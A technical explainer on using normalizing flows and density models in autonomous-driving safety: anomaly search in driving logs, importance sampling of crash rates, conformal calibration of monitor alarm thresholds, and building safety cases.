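*Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) uses a conditional density to search driving logs for unusual manoeuvres. Its system, Deep-Flow, represents eight seconds of a vehicle's motion as 80 positions, or 160 numbers, which PCA reduces to 12. The first mostly reflects how far the vehicle travels and the second how sharply it curves, while later ones capture details such as the shape of a lane change. The density is conditioned on the 32 nearest road users, 256 pieces of the map and the state of the traffic lights.

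Deep-Flow is a continuous flow, like FFJORD, but it trains by flow matching, which avoids solving the equation of motion during training. Each training step picks a random point from the Gaussian, a real trajectory and a random time between 0 and 1. The network learns the velocity, at that time, of a point moving in a straight line from the Gaussian point to the trajectory. If one of the 12 numbers is 0.2 at the Gaussian point and 1.0 in the trajectory, it reaches 0.6 at time 0.5 and the target velocity is 0.8. Lines between other pairs pass through the same place at different velocities, and the network learns the average, which is enough to turn the whole Gaussian into the distribution of real trajectories.

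Scoring works as in FFJORD. With only 12 numbers, the exact trace is affordable, and a score took 41 milliseconds.

Guillen-Perez trained Deep-Flow on 250,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on 8,856 others. The dataset has no anomaly labels, so he labelled a scene critical if the recording vehicle or another main road user braked harder than 5 m/s² or turned faster than 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second. Deep-Flow reached an AUROC of 0.766 on these labels, compared with 0.682 for a detector based only on hard braking.

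Rules defined the labels, so this comparison doesn't show that Deep-Flow finds danger better than rules do. A detector that applied both rules would have an AUROC of 1. If the braking detector used the same 5 m/s² limit, its AUROC of 0.682 implies that only about 36% of the critical scenes involved hard braking. The rest would come from the turning rule, which suits cars poorly. A car turning at that rate on a circle with a radius of 5 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. Some of these scenes may therefore show skids, and others may contain errors in the recorded heading.

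The rule-based labels also don't depend on context, unlike Deep-Flow's score. If a driver brakes hard because a child runs into the road, the label is "critical", and the AUROC falls if the model rates the braking as normal for that situation. Guillen-Perez also inspected high-scoring scenes that the rules hadn't flagged and found illegal U-turns, crossings of double yellow lines and aggressive cut-ins, which all count as false alarms in the AUROC. Finding such manoeuvres is the best reason to use the system, but he doesn't report what share of the top-ranked scenes were real violations. A team could find out by having people review the top few hundred.

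Guillen-Perez also proposes a "safety gate" at a log-likelihood of 130, because no critical scene in the test scored above it. Ordinary drives formed two groups, with log-likelihoods around 165 and 55. The critical scenes clustered around 50, so they overlap with the second group, which consists of complex city driving. Much of the AUROC may therefore come from separating simple drives from complex ones. Finding no critical scenes above 130 in one test set doesn't prove that none can score that high, although the paper describes the exclusion as mathematical.

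Deep-Flow's context includes one piece of information from the future, the lane nearest to the vehicle's final position. This keeps the model from rating a left turn as unusual merely because most cars go straight on. However, the score isn't available until the eight seconds are over, so it suits log searches better than alarms. It also omits the rarity of the destination. With g as the final lane, the full conditional density is

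p(x | C) = p(g | C) × p(x | g, C)

and Deep-Flow estimates only the last factor. If one car in 1,000 ends up in the opposite lane after a U-turn, the missing factor would have added 6.9 to its rareness score.

The training weights also change what the likelihood means. Guillen-Perez gave winding and jerky trajectories extra weight so that the network would learn them better, and reports that this improved the AUROC by 12%. But giving a manoeuvre ten times the weight has the same effect on training as making it ten times as common in the data. The likelihoods therefore no longer estimate how often manoeuvres occur on the road, though they can still be useful for ranking.

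### Braking habits as a signal

In *GDFlow*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) applied a flow to signals from inside a car. They wanted adaptive cruise control to brake the way its driver does, which requires filtering out untypical braking before the system learns from it. They recorded two drivers in two Hyundai electric models. Company experts labelled each braking profile, counting it as normal if the deceleration eased gradually to zero.

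Between 53% and 67% of the profiles in each dataset were "anomalies", so the word here means a profile that poorly represents the driver's habits, not a rare or dangerous one. A flow can also assign low likelihoods to normal profiles, so training raises a low quantile of the log-likelihoods instead of their average. This focuses training on the normal profiles with the lowest likelihoods.

When Lee and colleagues trained GDFlow on three combinations of car and driver and tested it on the fourth, the AUROC was 0.60, 0.81, 0.96 or 0.61, depending on which one they held out. The 0.96 comes from the smallest dataset, which has 15 profiles. GDFlow beat an earlier flow in all four tests, but such small datasets give little idea of how it would work for other drivers. The team planned to deploy it in the Genesis GV90 by March 2026.

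### Estimating a crash rate

Searching for unusual events or raising an alarm only requires ranking events by how likely they are, but estimating a crash rate requires the probabilities themselves. Looking for strange manoeuvres also isn't enough to find most crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. It therefore proposes testing the car in simulated everyday traffic to estimate how often it crashes.

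Let p(x) be the density of scenario x in real traffic, and let R(x) be 1 if the simulated car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. The crash probability is the average of R(x) over scenarios distributed according to p. Plain sampling estimates it by drawing scenarios from p and counting the crashes.

If the crash probability is one in a million, 100 million runs produce about 100 crashes. This count typically varies by its square root, 10, so the relative error is 10%. Real probabilities can be lower. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million.

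Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different density q, under which crashes are common, and corrects for this with weights:

crash probability ≈ (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If q produces a scenario 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, a crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every crash that p can.

Suppose the sampler makes crashes happen in one run out of ten, and every crash carries a weight of 0.00001. In 900 runs we expect 90 crashes, which gives an estimated crash rate of 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million, matching the true rate. The number of crashes has a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9, which is again 10% of the expected total, so 900 runs with the sampler give the same relative precision as 100 million without it.

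*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general rule that estimation becomes possible at around exp(D) runs, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sampler from the distribution of interest, here that of real crashes. In the example, exp(D) is a million for plain sampling and 10 for the sampler. An error of 10% takes about 100 times exp(D) runs.

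The best possible sampler would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as they occur in real traffic. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the formula for this sampler contains the crash probability we want to estimate. Engineers therefore have to approximate the sampler.

### A flow as the sampler

In *Flow to Rare Events*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a Real NVP flow for this approximation. They studied cars following one another on German highways, using drone recordings from the highD dataset. They used a Gaussian mixture as p, with four variables: the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the leading car's acceleration. The car under test followed a standard formula for keeping its distance, but they limited its braking to 4.5 m/s² because a car using the original formula never crashes.

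Crashes were too rare to train a flow on, so the researchers weighted every scene by exp(−TTC), where TTC is the time to collision in seconds if both cars keep their speed. A scene with a TTC of 2 seconds gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a TTC of 10 seconds. The flow learns the density of these weighted scenes, which shifts it towards dangerous scenes without needing any crash examples. During the simulation, the program draws a new acceleration for the leading car at each of ten steps and multiplies the weights together.

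| Sampling method | Estimated collision rate | Tests needed for a margin of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real-traffic density | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 720,000 |
| Flow | 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |

The two collision rates differ by 11%, which is within the margin of error. The flow needed 86.1% fewer tests, a sevenfold reduction. This is useful but far smaller than the reduction in the example above, partly because these crashes were less rare. The sampler was good at creating close calls. TTC fell below 10 seconds in 97.5% of its scenarios, compared with 4.4% of ordinary ones. Ye and colleagues suspect that their simple network didn't raise the probability of actual crashes enough.

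The method's weights are worth checking before reuse. At each step, the program computes the conditional density of the leading car's acceleration by dividing one fitted flow's density by another's. Because the team trained the two flows separately, the result is not guaranteed to integrate to 1. If it integrates to 1.02 at every step, the final weight is about 18% too small after ten steps.

Both rows of the table also use the same Gaussian mixture to model p, the density of real traffic, so their agreement supports the sampler's accuracy but can't reveal an error in p.

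### When the density model is wrong in the tail

Crashes happen mostly in the tail of p, among the shortest gaps and hardest braking, where recordings are fewest. An error in the modelled density there biases the estimate. If the model makes crash scenarios 40 times too rare, every crash gets a fortieth of its proper weight, and more runs reduce the estimate's variance without correcting the bias.

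de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, found a gap of this size. They took 2,916 highD recordings of a vehicle cutting in ahead of another and described each by three speeds and a distance. They fitted p to the same recordings with a flow and with a kernel density estimate, then simulated how a standard driver model would cope. The crash probability was about 40 times as high with the kernel estimate.

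Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. With enough training data, the flow gave held-out cut-ins a higher average likelihood than the kernel estimate did, but ordinary cut-ins dominate that average. On the most extreme cut-ins, the kernel estimate did better when both models had 40% of the data or less, and about equally well with more. The flow may put too little probability in the tail, and the kernel estimate may put too much there because it spreads a bump around every example, including the outermost ones. Fitting only one model would hide this disagreement, so it makes sense to fit at least two and report the crash rate from each.

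The problem is easy to reproduce with one variable. Suppose we model it with either a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails. In 1,000 recordings, we would expect 23 values above 2 from the Gaussian and 30 from the Laplace, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. But a value above 6 is about 100,000 times as likely under the Laplace, so if crashes begin at 6, the estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on which distribution we choose.

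Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022), in *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, point out that flows tend to concentrate on the body of a distribution because few samples come from the tail. They replace the Gaussian base with one whose tails can be heavier. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, argue that networks train poorly on the extreme inputs that such a base produces. They keep the Gaussian and add a final layer that stretches the tails, which worked better in their experiments. Either method lets a flow have heavy tails, but someone still has to estimate how heavy they are from a few extreme recordings.

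### Crashes that the sampler misses

A poor sampler causes a different error, even if p is perfect. Suppose crashes still happen one time in ten, but their weights now vary. Of every 1,000 crashes, 999 have a weight of 0.000005 and one has a weight of 0.005. The true probability is still one in a million, and the rare high-weight crashes account for half of it.

A heavily weighted crash appears once in 10,000 runs, so a test of 900 runs has a 91% chance of containing none. When it contains none, the estimate is about half the true value, but the relative error measured from the sample is still around 10% because all the crashes in it have the same weight. Reducing the true relative error to 10% would take about 250,000 runs.

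The error can even be infinite, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes. This happens, for instance, when real values follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, crashes are values above some limit, and the sampler is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.6. The weights then grow so fast in the tail that their variance is infinite. De Gelder and colleagues therefore prefer a sampler that is too wide to one that is too narrow. They built theirs from a kernel density estimate even when they used a flow as p, accepting that it might need more runs.

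A sampler can also miss an entire type of crash. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case with one standard Gaussian variable and crashes at both extremes. Suppose the car crashes above 4, when the vehicle ahead brakes too hard, and below −3, when a vehicle behind closes in too fast. A sampler centred on 4 finds many crashes of the first type but practically never draws a value below −3. Its estimate of the crash probability settles at 0.00003, while the true value is 0.0014, about 44 times as high. The error can't be detected from the results, because the crashes the sampler does find have well-behaved weights.

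One precaution is to draw a fixed share of scenarios, say 10%, from p. The combined density is then never less than a tenth of p, so no weight exceeds 10 and the variance stays finite. But this doesn't speed up the search for a missed type of crash. In the example, a crash below −3 would occur about once in 7,400 runs.

Arief and colleagues instead aim for an upper bound on the crash probability. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every crash, then place part of the sampler at each point where a crash is locally most likely. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the bound is too high, which is safer than a bound that is too low. The guarantee holds only if making a scenario more extreme in certain directions never turns a crash into a safe outcome. That is plausible for a shrinking gap between two cars, but less so at a junction, where a car that arrives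 a second later may miss the other vehicle.

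## Setting the alarm threshold and testing a monitor

A team usually has to set a runtime monitor's alarm threshold using only data from normal driving. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that nobody has a representative collection of anomalies. A team can therefore measure the monitor's false-alarm rate, but not the share of all possible anomalies it would catch.

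The team first holds back some normal drives from training. It decides how many false alarms it can accept and sets the threshold at the score that produces that number on the held-back drives. Then it chooses how to combine scores from successive frames and what the car should do when an alarm goes off. It repeats the calibration each time it updates the perception network and before the car drives in a new city.

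### How many false alarms a car can afford

At 10 frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal frames, a common choice in benchmarks, would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, and the monitor flags 95% of anomalous frames and 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it correctly flags 0.95 on average and wrongly flags about 5,000. Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real, so a safety driver would soon ignore them all.

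Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003%. If the monitor still caught 95% of anomalous frames, about one alarm in four would be real, but a monitor with a threshold this strict will usually catch far fewer of those frames.

Showing that the false-alarm rate is this low takes a lot of data. If frames are independent and the true rate is 1 in 36,000, the chance of no false alarm in n normal frames is (1 − 1/36,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 108,000. A team that tests 108,000 independent normal frames without an alarm can be 95% confident that the rate is at most one an hour.

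### Why neighbouring frames are not independent

A camera records 108,000 frames in three hours, but two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same street. If a reflection on a wet road pushes one frame over the threshold, it will probably push the next one over too.

Suppose false alarms come in runs of 300 frames, or 30 seconds. A monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 360, a hundred times the permitted rate, would have one run every three hours on average. It would have a 37% chance of completing a three-hour test without an alarm. Showing that a monitor flags fewer than one frame in 36,000 would take about 900 hours without an alarm.

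A team could count each run of consecutive alarms as one alarm, because the car responds to it only once. Three hours would then be enough in principle, if they were a random sample of all the driving the car will do. The team should take short stretches from many drives, because three hours from one dry afternoon would not be such a sample.

The held-out data used to set the threshold should consist of whole drives. If a team shuffles the frames of each drive and trains on half of them, the density model trains on near copies of the held-out frames and gives those frames low rareness scores. The threshold is then too low, and the car raises more false alarms on new streets than the team expected from the test.

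### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns held-out scores into a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Given n held-out normal frames, it assigns a new frame with rareness score s the p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out frames and α = 1%, it raises an alarm if at most nine held-out scores are at least as high as the new one. A normal frame is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time.

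This works for any score and doesn't assume a bell curve, but it requires the frames to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee covers only false alarms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that a method needs a good score to flag outliers effectively.

The limit holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this may not satisfy a team that has only one. With 999 independent calibration frames and a target of 1%, about one team in twenty would have an actual false-alarm rate above 1.6%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024), Novello, Dalmau and Andeol tested the theory on house-number images,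 using 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each. The false-alarm rates varied from set to set almost exactly as predicted.

The relative variation is much larger at very low rates. If each team uses the highest of 35,999 independent scores as its threshold, the teams will average one false alarm an hour, but 5% of them will have a rate of three or more an hour. Bates and colleagues give a stricter method that lets a team choose how confident it wants to be that the threshold from its own calibration set meets the target rate. For a single threshold, using the highest of 108,000 independent scores gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most one false alarm an hour.

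The guarantee no longer holds if driving conditions change. Suppose the scores of normal frames follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for one false alarm an hour is then 4.03 above the mean. If rain adds 1 to every score, the monitor raises about 44 false alarms an hour.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds this kind of error by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. It adds that this distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to recent data. The error then stays small if conditions drift slowly or if plenty of data have come in since a sudden change, but a car that has just entered a tunnel has too little new data for this to help.

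A rise in alarms can indicate that conditions have changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. According to *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a low p-value may come from a rare but normal input, an out-of-distribution input, or training data that were not independent and identically distributed.

### Combining scores over time

A passing lorry or a flash of sunlight can raise the score for a single frame, so one frame is a weak basis for an alarm. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) combines p-values using a martingale, a running total that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A simple version starts the total at 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p at each frame, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it.

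If the p-values of normal frames are independent and uniform, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) sets α to 0.001, so the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000. If the total starts at 1, five consecutive frames with a p-value of 0.01 trigger the alarm in half a second.

The total tends to shrink during normal driving. After one minute it is typically around e⁻¹¹⁶, and it would then take 77 such frames, or almost eight seconds, to reach 1,000. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* therefore includes a version with restarts that detects later changes more easily.

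Video violates the assumption behind this limit, because five neighbouring frames of one odd shop front are almost the same observation, yet the martingale counts them as five. Even with independent frames, all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are low by chance, every later p-value tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence raises the error rate of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, from the intended 5% to 20.5% when samples are large and there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs.

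A team can avoid both problems by calibrating on whole drives. It records the highest combined score from each held-out drive and, if there are 99 such drives, uses the highest of the 99 values as the threshold. A new drive of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm, however strongly its frames depend on one another. As with single frames, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

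Robotics researchers already calibrate this way, for example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which notes that exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot gets a new task.

*ConfGuard* (2026) compared calibrating on separate time windows with calibrating on whole trajectories, using two machine-maintenance datasets. Calibrating on windows missed the 5% false-alarm target. The monitor left rejected windows out of its history, so one rejection could lead to a run of others. Calibrating on whole trajectories met the target on both datasets.

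Calibrating the threshold on whole drives requires many drives because each drive yields only one value. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 one-hour drives takes at least 999 hours of held-out driving.

### The time an alarm takes

At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in the half second it takes to collect five frames, and it travels further while the monitor computes the score. *ProbGuard* (2025), which uses a learned probability model to predict whether a system will stay safe, took about 101 milliseconds per check in a driving test. This gives an idea of the delay, although ProbGuard isn't a density monitor. At 10 frames a second, a check of that length takes a whole frame interval, and the car covers another 2.8 metres.

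Running the check less often saves computing time but can delay the alarm. If the car waits for the result before acting on each frame, every manoeuvre becomes slower. Otherwise, the car may already have acted on an incorrect perception of the road when the alarm arrives.

A density monitor that reuses the perception network's features only has to calculate the score, which can take very little compute. Keser and colleagues include a score that compares a new image's features with the average features of the training images, so the compute per image doesn't grow with the size of the training set.

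### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that specifies, for each alert, the immediate action, how to assess the impact and how to fix the cause. The immediate action can create a risk even when the alarm is correct.

Slowing down is the mildest response. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 7 metres from 30 km/h. But if the car brakes that hard from 50 km/h, a driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, even when braking equally hard. The car could slow down gently instead, but that gives little protection against an object close ahead.

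A complete stop ends the danger of driving on while misperceiving the road, but it makes the car an obstacle to others. Stopping in a parking bay is usually harmless, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing can be worse than driving on. The car also needs its perception system to find a safe place to stop, just when the alarm indicates that the system may be unreliable. Heavy rain could trigger the alarm in many cars at once and stop them across a city.

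A remote operator can quickly recognise a sofa or a carnival float, but only with a working connection and enough time. If each car raises one false alarm an hour and each alarm takes two minutes, an operator can handle at most 30 cars. In the earlier rain example, with 44 false alarms an hour, a single car would need 88 minutes of attention every hour. Operators who see mostly false alarms may also start approving alarms without looking carefully.

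A team can set a separate threshold for each response. The car might only save the clip for labelling at a low score, increase its distance to the car ahead at a higher one, and stop only at the highest. Each response can then have its own acceptable false-alarm rate, because saving ten unnecessary clips an hour does little harm, while stopping unnecessarily that often would make the car unusable.

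### Recalibrating after an update or in a new city

Retraining the perception network changes its features. If the monitor uses those features, the team has to refit the density model and set the threshold again, even if the new network is more accurate. *ConfGuard* adds that calibration data must come from the conditions the monitor will run in, so a threshold set in one city needs checking in another.

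Recalibration in a new city can also hide a problem. If the monitor alarms constantly because the streets look unfamiliar, raising the threshold would stop the alarms without improving the perception network's performance on those streets. The team should first measure the network's errors in the new city and retrain it if necessary.

Some monitors adjust their own thresholds while running, which makes this risk greater. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule that raises the threshold a little after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet frame:

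new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η is the size of the adjustment. If the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate settles at α even when a fault has permanently raised the scores.

Suppose η is 0.1 and a damaged camera suddenly raises every score by 2. Atarmla proves that, with independent noise, the fault causes 2/0.1 = 20 extra alarms in total. After that, the alarm rate returns to normal even though the camera is still damaged.

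Slow faults are even harder to notice. If dirt on the lens raises the scores by 0.0001 per frame, they rise by 3.6 in an hour. The threshold rises with them, so the alarm rate increases by only 0.0001/0.1, or 0.1 percentage points.

Atarmla also proves that any monitor that must tolerate harmless drift up to some speed in either direction can't reliably detect faults that develop at up to twice that speed. For example, if the light lowers the scores by 1 an hour while a fault raises them by 2, the result looks exactly like a harmless rise of 1 an hour. So a steady alarm rate doesn't prove that a self-adjusting monitor still works. If a team recalibrates only at planned times, on drives that someone has checked, it can compare the new scores with the old ones.

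### When a high AUROC doesn't help

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a car can use only those with very few false alarms. Suppose one detector scores 60% of anomalies above every normal frame and the other 40% no better than chance, which gives it an AUROC of 0.80. A second detector gives normal frames and anomalies Gaussian scores with the same spread and reaches an AUROC of 0.95. At one false alarm an hour, the first catches at least 60% of anomalous frames, while the second catches about 4%.

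Benchmark figures also depend on which normal images are in the test set. Novello and colleagues correct AUROC so that, with 99% confidence, the false-alarm rates used to compute it are not underestimated. On standard image benchmarks, the correction lowered AUROC by roughly one or two percentage points, which is a small drop but often larger than the difference between leading methods.

Even if a good threshold exists, the team still has to find it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors on image classifiers against nine threats each, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. They first chose thresholds using the F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 runs, the chosen threshold rejected every test image.

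Rebalancing the data or maximising the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted, gave better results. The best thresholds came from tuning on examples of the threat used in the test. Without such examples, tuning on normal images alone worked better than adding unrelated threats. A benchmark that tunes and tests on the same kind of anomaly therefore overstates how well a monitor will handle unfamiliar anomalies.

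The g-mean is a poor guide for setting a car's alarm threshold because it doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. A threshold that catches 95% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of normal frames has a g-mean of 0.92. One that catches 60% with almost no false alarms has a g-mean of 0.77. The first has the higher g-mean, but at 10 frames per second it would raise 3,600 false alarms an hour.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) offers an alternative to F1 that guarantees a minimum catch rate. It calibrates the threshold on labelled examples of the event the monitor should detect. This suits known hazards, but a team has no labelled examples of unknown ones.

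### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch the perception network's errors, whether or not the input is OOD. They call an input on which the network is wrong "out of model scope". One reason they give is that OOD has no clear boundary. In one test, a classifier was right on 94% of the original images, 80% after they were brightened by a factor of 2, and 38% at a factor of 4. It is hard to say when the images became OOD, but easy to check whether each prediction was right.

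Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and nothing else. They tested it on 27 combinations of normal and OOD images, with two classifiers for each. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

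In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by errors caught, so a team that chose its monitor from an OOD benchmark could pick the wrong one.

Even a perfect OOD detector catches only a tiny share of a classifier's errors when anomalies are as rare as they are on the road. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If a test contains equal numbers of both, the detector catches 93% of the errors. If only one image in 100,000 shows a new kind of object, the same detector catches about one error in 7,000.

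OOD detection is still useful because a team can measure and work to reduce errors on familiar scenes before release, but it can't measure errors on things it has never recorded. The experiments also used small images with one label each, whereas a segmentation network gets some pixels wrong in almost every road scene. A driving team therefore first has to decide which errors matter, such as missing a pedestrian within braking distance.

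Guérin and colleagues suggest an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only on training images that the network gets right. For one monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

Later work on aircraft landing systems has taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines an out-of-scope input as one for which the network's internal features lack the content that its prediction normally relies on. A monitor can check this during a flight, when the right answer is unknown, but the check requires access to the network and an understanding of its features.

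Li and colleagues argue that methods based on a network's uncertainty wrongly treat uncertain inputs as out-of-distribution. A monitor that flags a hard but familiar object may prevent an error, but the flag doesn't show whether the car has left the conditions its makers tested.

Density can still give some warning of errors. In Keser and colleagues' test on Indian streets, segmentation improved steadily as they discarded more of the unfamiliar images, by about 1 percentage point after the first quarter and about 3 after half.

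A driving team can test both uses on the same held-out drives, with the threshold fixed in advance. The team counts false alarms per hour, then lists the serious perception errors and checks how many had an alarm early enough for the planned response. An alarm half a second before impact counts as a detection in a benchmark, but it leaves a car at 50 km/h only 7 metres to brake.

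## What a density monitor adds to the safety case for a self-driving system

A developer who has tested a density monitor still has to explain why its alarms make the car safer. That explanation belongs in the safety case, which combines documented evidence with a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In their review, Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build a safety case for a machine-learning component. The engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how the component could contribute to each, and set safety requirements for it. Someone has to approve the case before the vehicle goes into service, and the developer has to keep it up to date afterwards.

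### From the first requirements to the latest update

Density scores can provide evidence at almost every stage of this process. When engineers specify the system, they define the ODD by setting limits on conditions such as rain and wind. They should also set testable numerical requirements for the detector. Hodge and colleagues suggest specifying a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than simply asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement should also list the anomalies used in the test, because a detection rate is hard to interpret without them.

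After collecting data, a team has to argue that the data cover the ODD, include nothing irrelevant, are suitably balanced, and were not distorted by collection or processing. Suppose the ODD includes tunnels, and the team fits a density model to its training data with a threshold that flags 1% of held-out frames as unusual. If the model flags 1.2% of street frames on new drives but 15% of tunnel frames, the team probably needs more tunnel recordings. The high tunnel rate is stronger evidence of a gap than similar rates everywhere would be of full coverage, because the new drives may have missed the same things as the old ones.

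The density model also inherits faults in its training data. If a few thousand frames from a car with a cracked lens get into the data, the model learns to treat the cracks as normal. The York review cites a comparison in which 20 OOD detectors performed worse, in ways that were hard to predict, when trained on wrongly labelled images.

Before release, testers independent of the developers can use low-density regions to choose further tests. If few training images show cyclists at dusk, the testers can record or simulate more of them and measure the perception network's errors. They also need to test ordinary scenes, because the network can fail there too. Hodge and colleagues mention that release criteria can include the frequency and accuracy of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. If a region remains poorly covered, engineers can collect more data there or exclude the region from the operational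 design domain (ODD).

After release, the monitor flags individual unusual inputs. The team should also check for gradual changes across the fleet. Suppose the alarm threshold is 12 and the median rareness score rises from 4.0 to 4.6 over a winter. Few cars raise an alarm, but the typical frame is now less like the training data, so the team should check whether perception errors have also increased. If they have, the team may need to update the perception network, the monitor, the ODD and the safety case together.

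### Three reasons for a failure

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three ways an input can be a problem. The distinction matters for the safety case because each problem needs a different remedy. The table adds a third case to the two traffic signs described earlier.

| Source of the problem | Example | Probable density score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is outside the ODD | A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe | Often low density, but not always | Recognise the limit of the ODD and respond |
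| The input is inside the ODD, but the data hardly cover it | A European sign that appears in only a few training images | Low density, if the features show the difference | Collect and label more examples |
| The data cover the input, but the network has not learned it | A sign that the network fails to learn because of its training settings | Normal density, so no alarm | Change the network or its training |

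A density model is best suited to finding gaps in the data. It is less reliable for detecting the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), because many of those limits are legal or practical. A road just outside the permitted area may look exactly like one inside it, and a map will show the difference better than any image score.

A density monitor is least able to find flaws in the network itself, because even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses errors on familiar inputs. The team has to find these flaws by comparing the network's predictions with correct labels.

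A monitor can also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. The York review describes a robot that uses a camera to avoid collisions and was trained only in buildings with white ceilings. The monitor may flag a black ceiling as unfamiliar, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. Stopping the robot there would make it less useful without making it safer.

### A short safety argument

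Suppose a company wants to use a density monitor in a driverless shuttle that travels at up to 40 km/h in one town, in daylight and dry weather. The company's main claim is that the monitor reduces the risk of hitting objects that the perception network misses. The table breaks this claim into five smaller ones. In safety engineering, a defeater is an objection that would invalidate a claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
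|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags unfamiliar objects that the network misses | Tests on whole categories of object withheld from development | Later objects stand out as clearly as the withheld ones | A dangerous object has almost the same features as bare road |
| The alarm comes early enough | Track tests at 40 km/h, using the longest computing time | The object is visible from far enough away | An object rolls out from behind a parked van |
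| The response reduces the risk | Simulations and track tests with traffic behind the shuttle | Other drivers react as they did in the tests | The shuttle stops in the path of an ambulance |
| False alarms add less risk than correct alarms remove | Whole drives held out from development, with a fixed threshold | Future drives resemble the held-out ones | Low autumn sun triples the number of alarms |
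| The argument remains valid after release | Fleet records and new tests after every update | The company finds out about missed objects | A near miss leaves no record |

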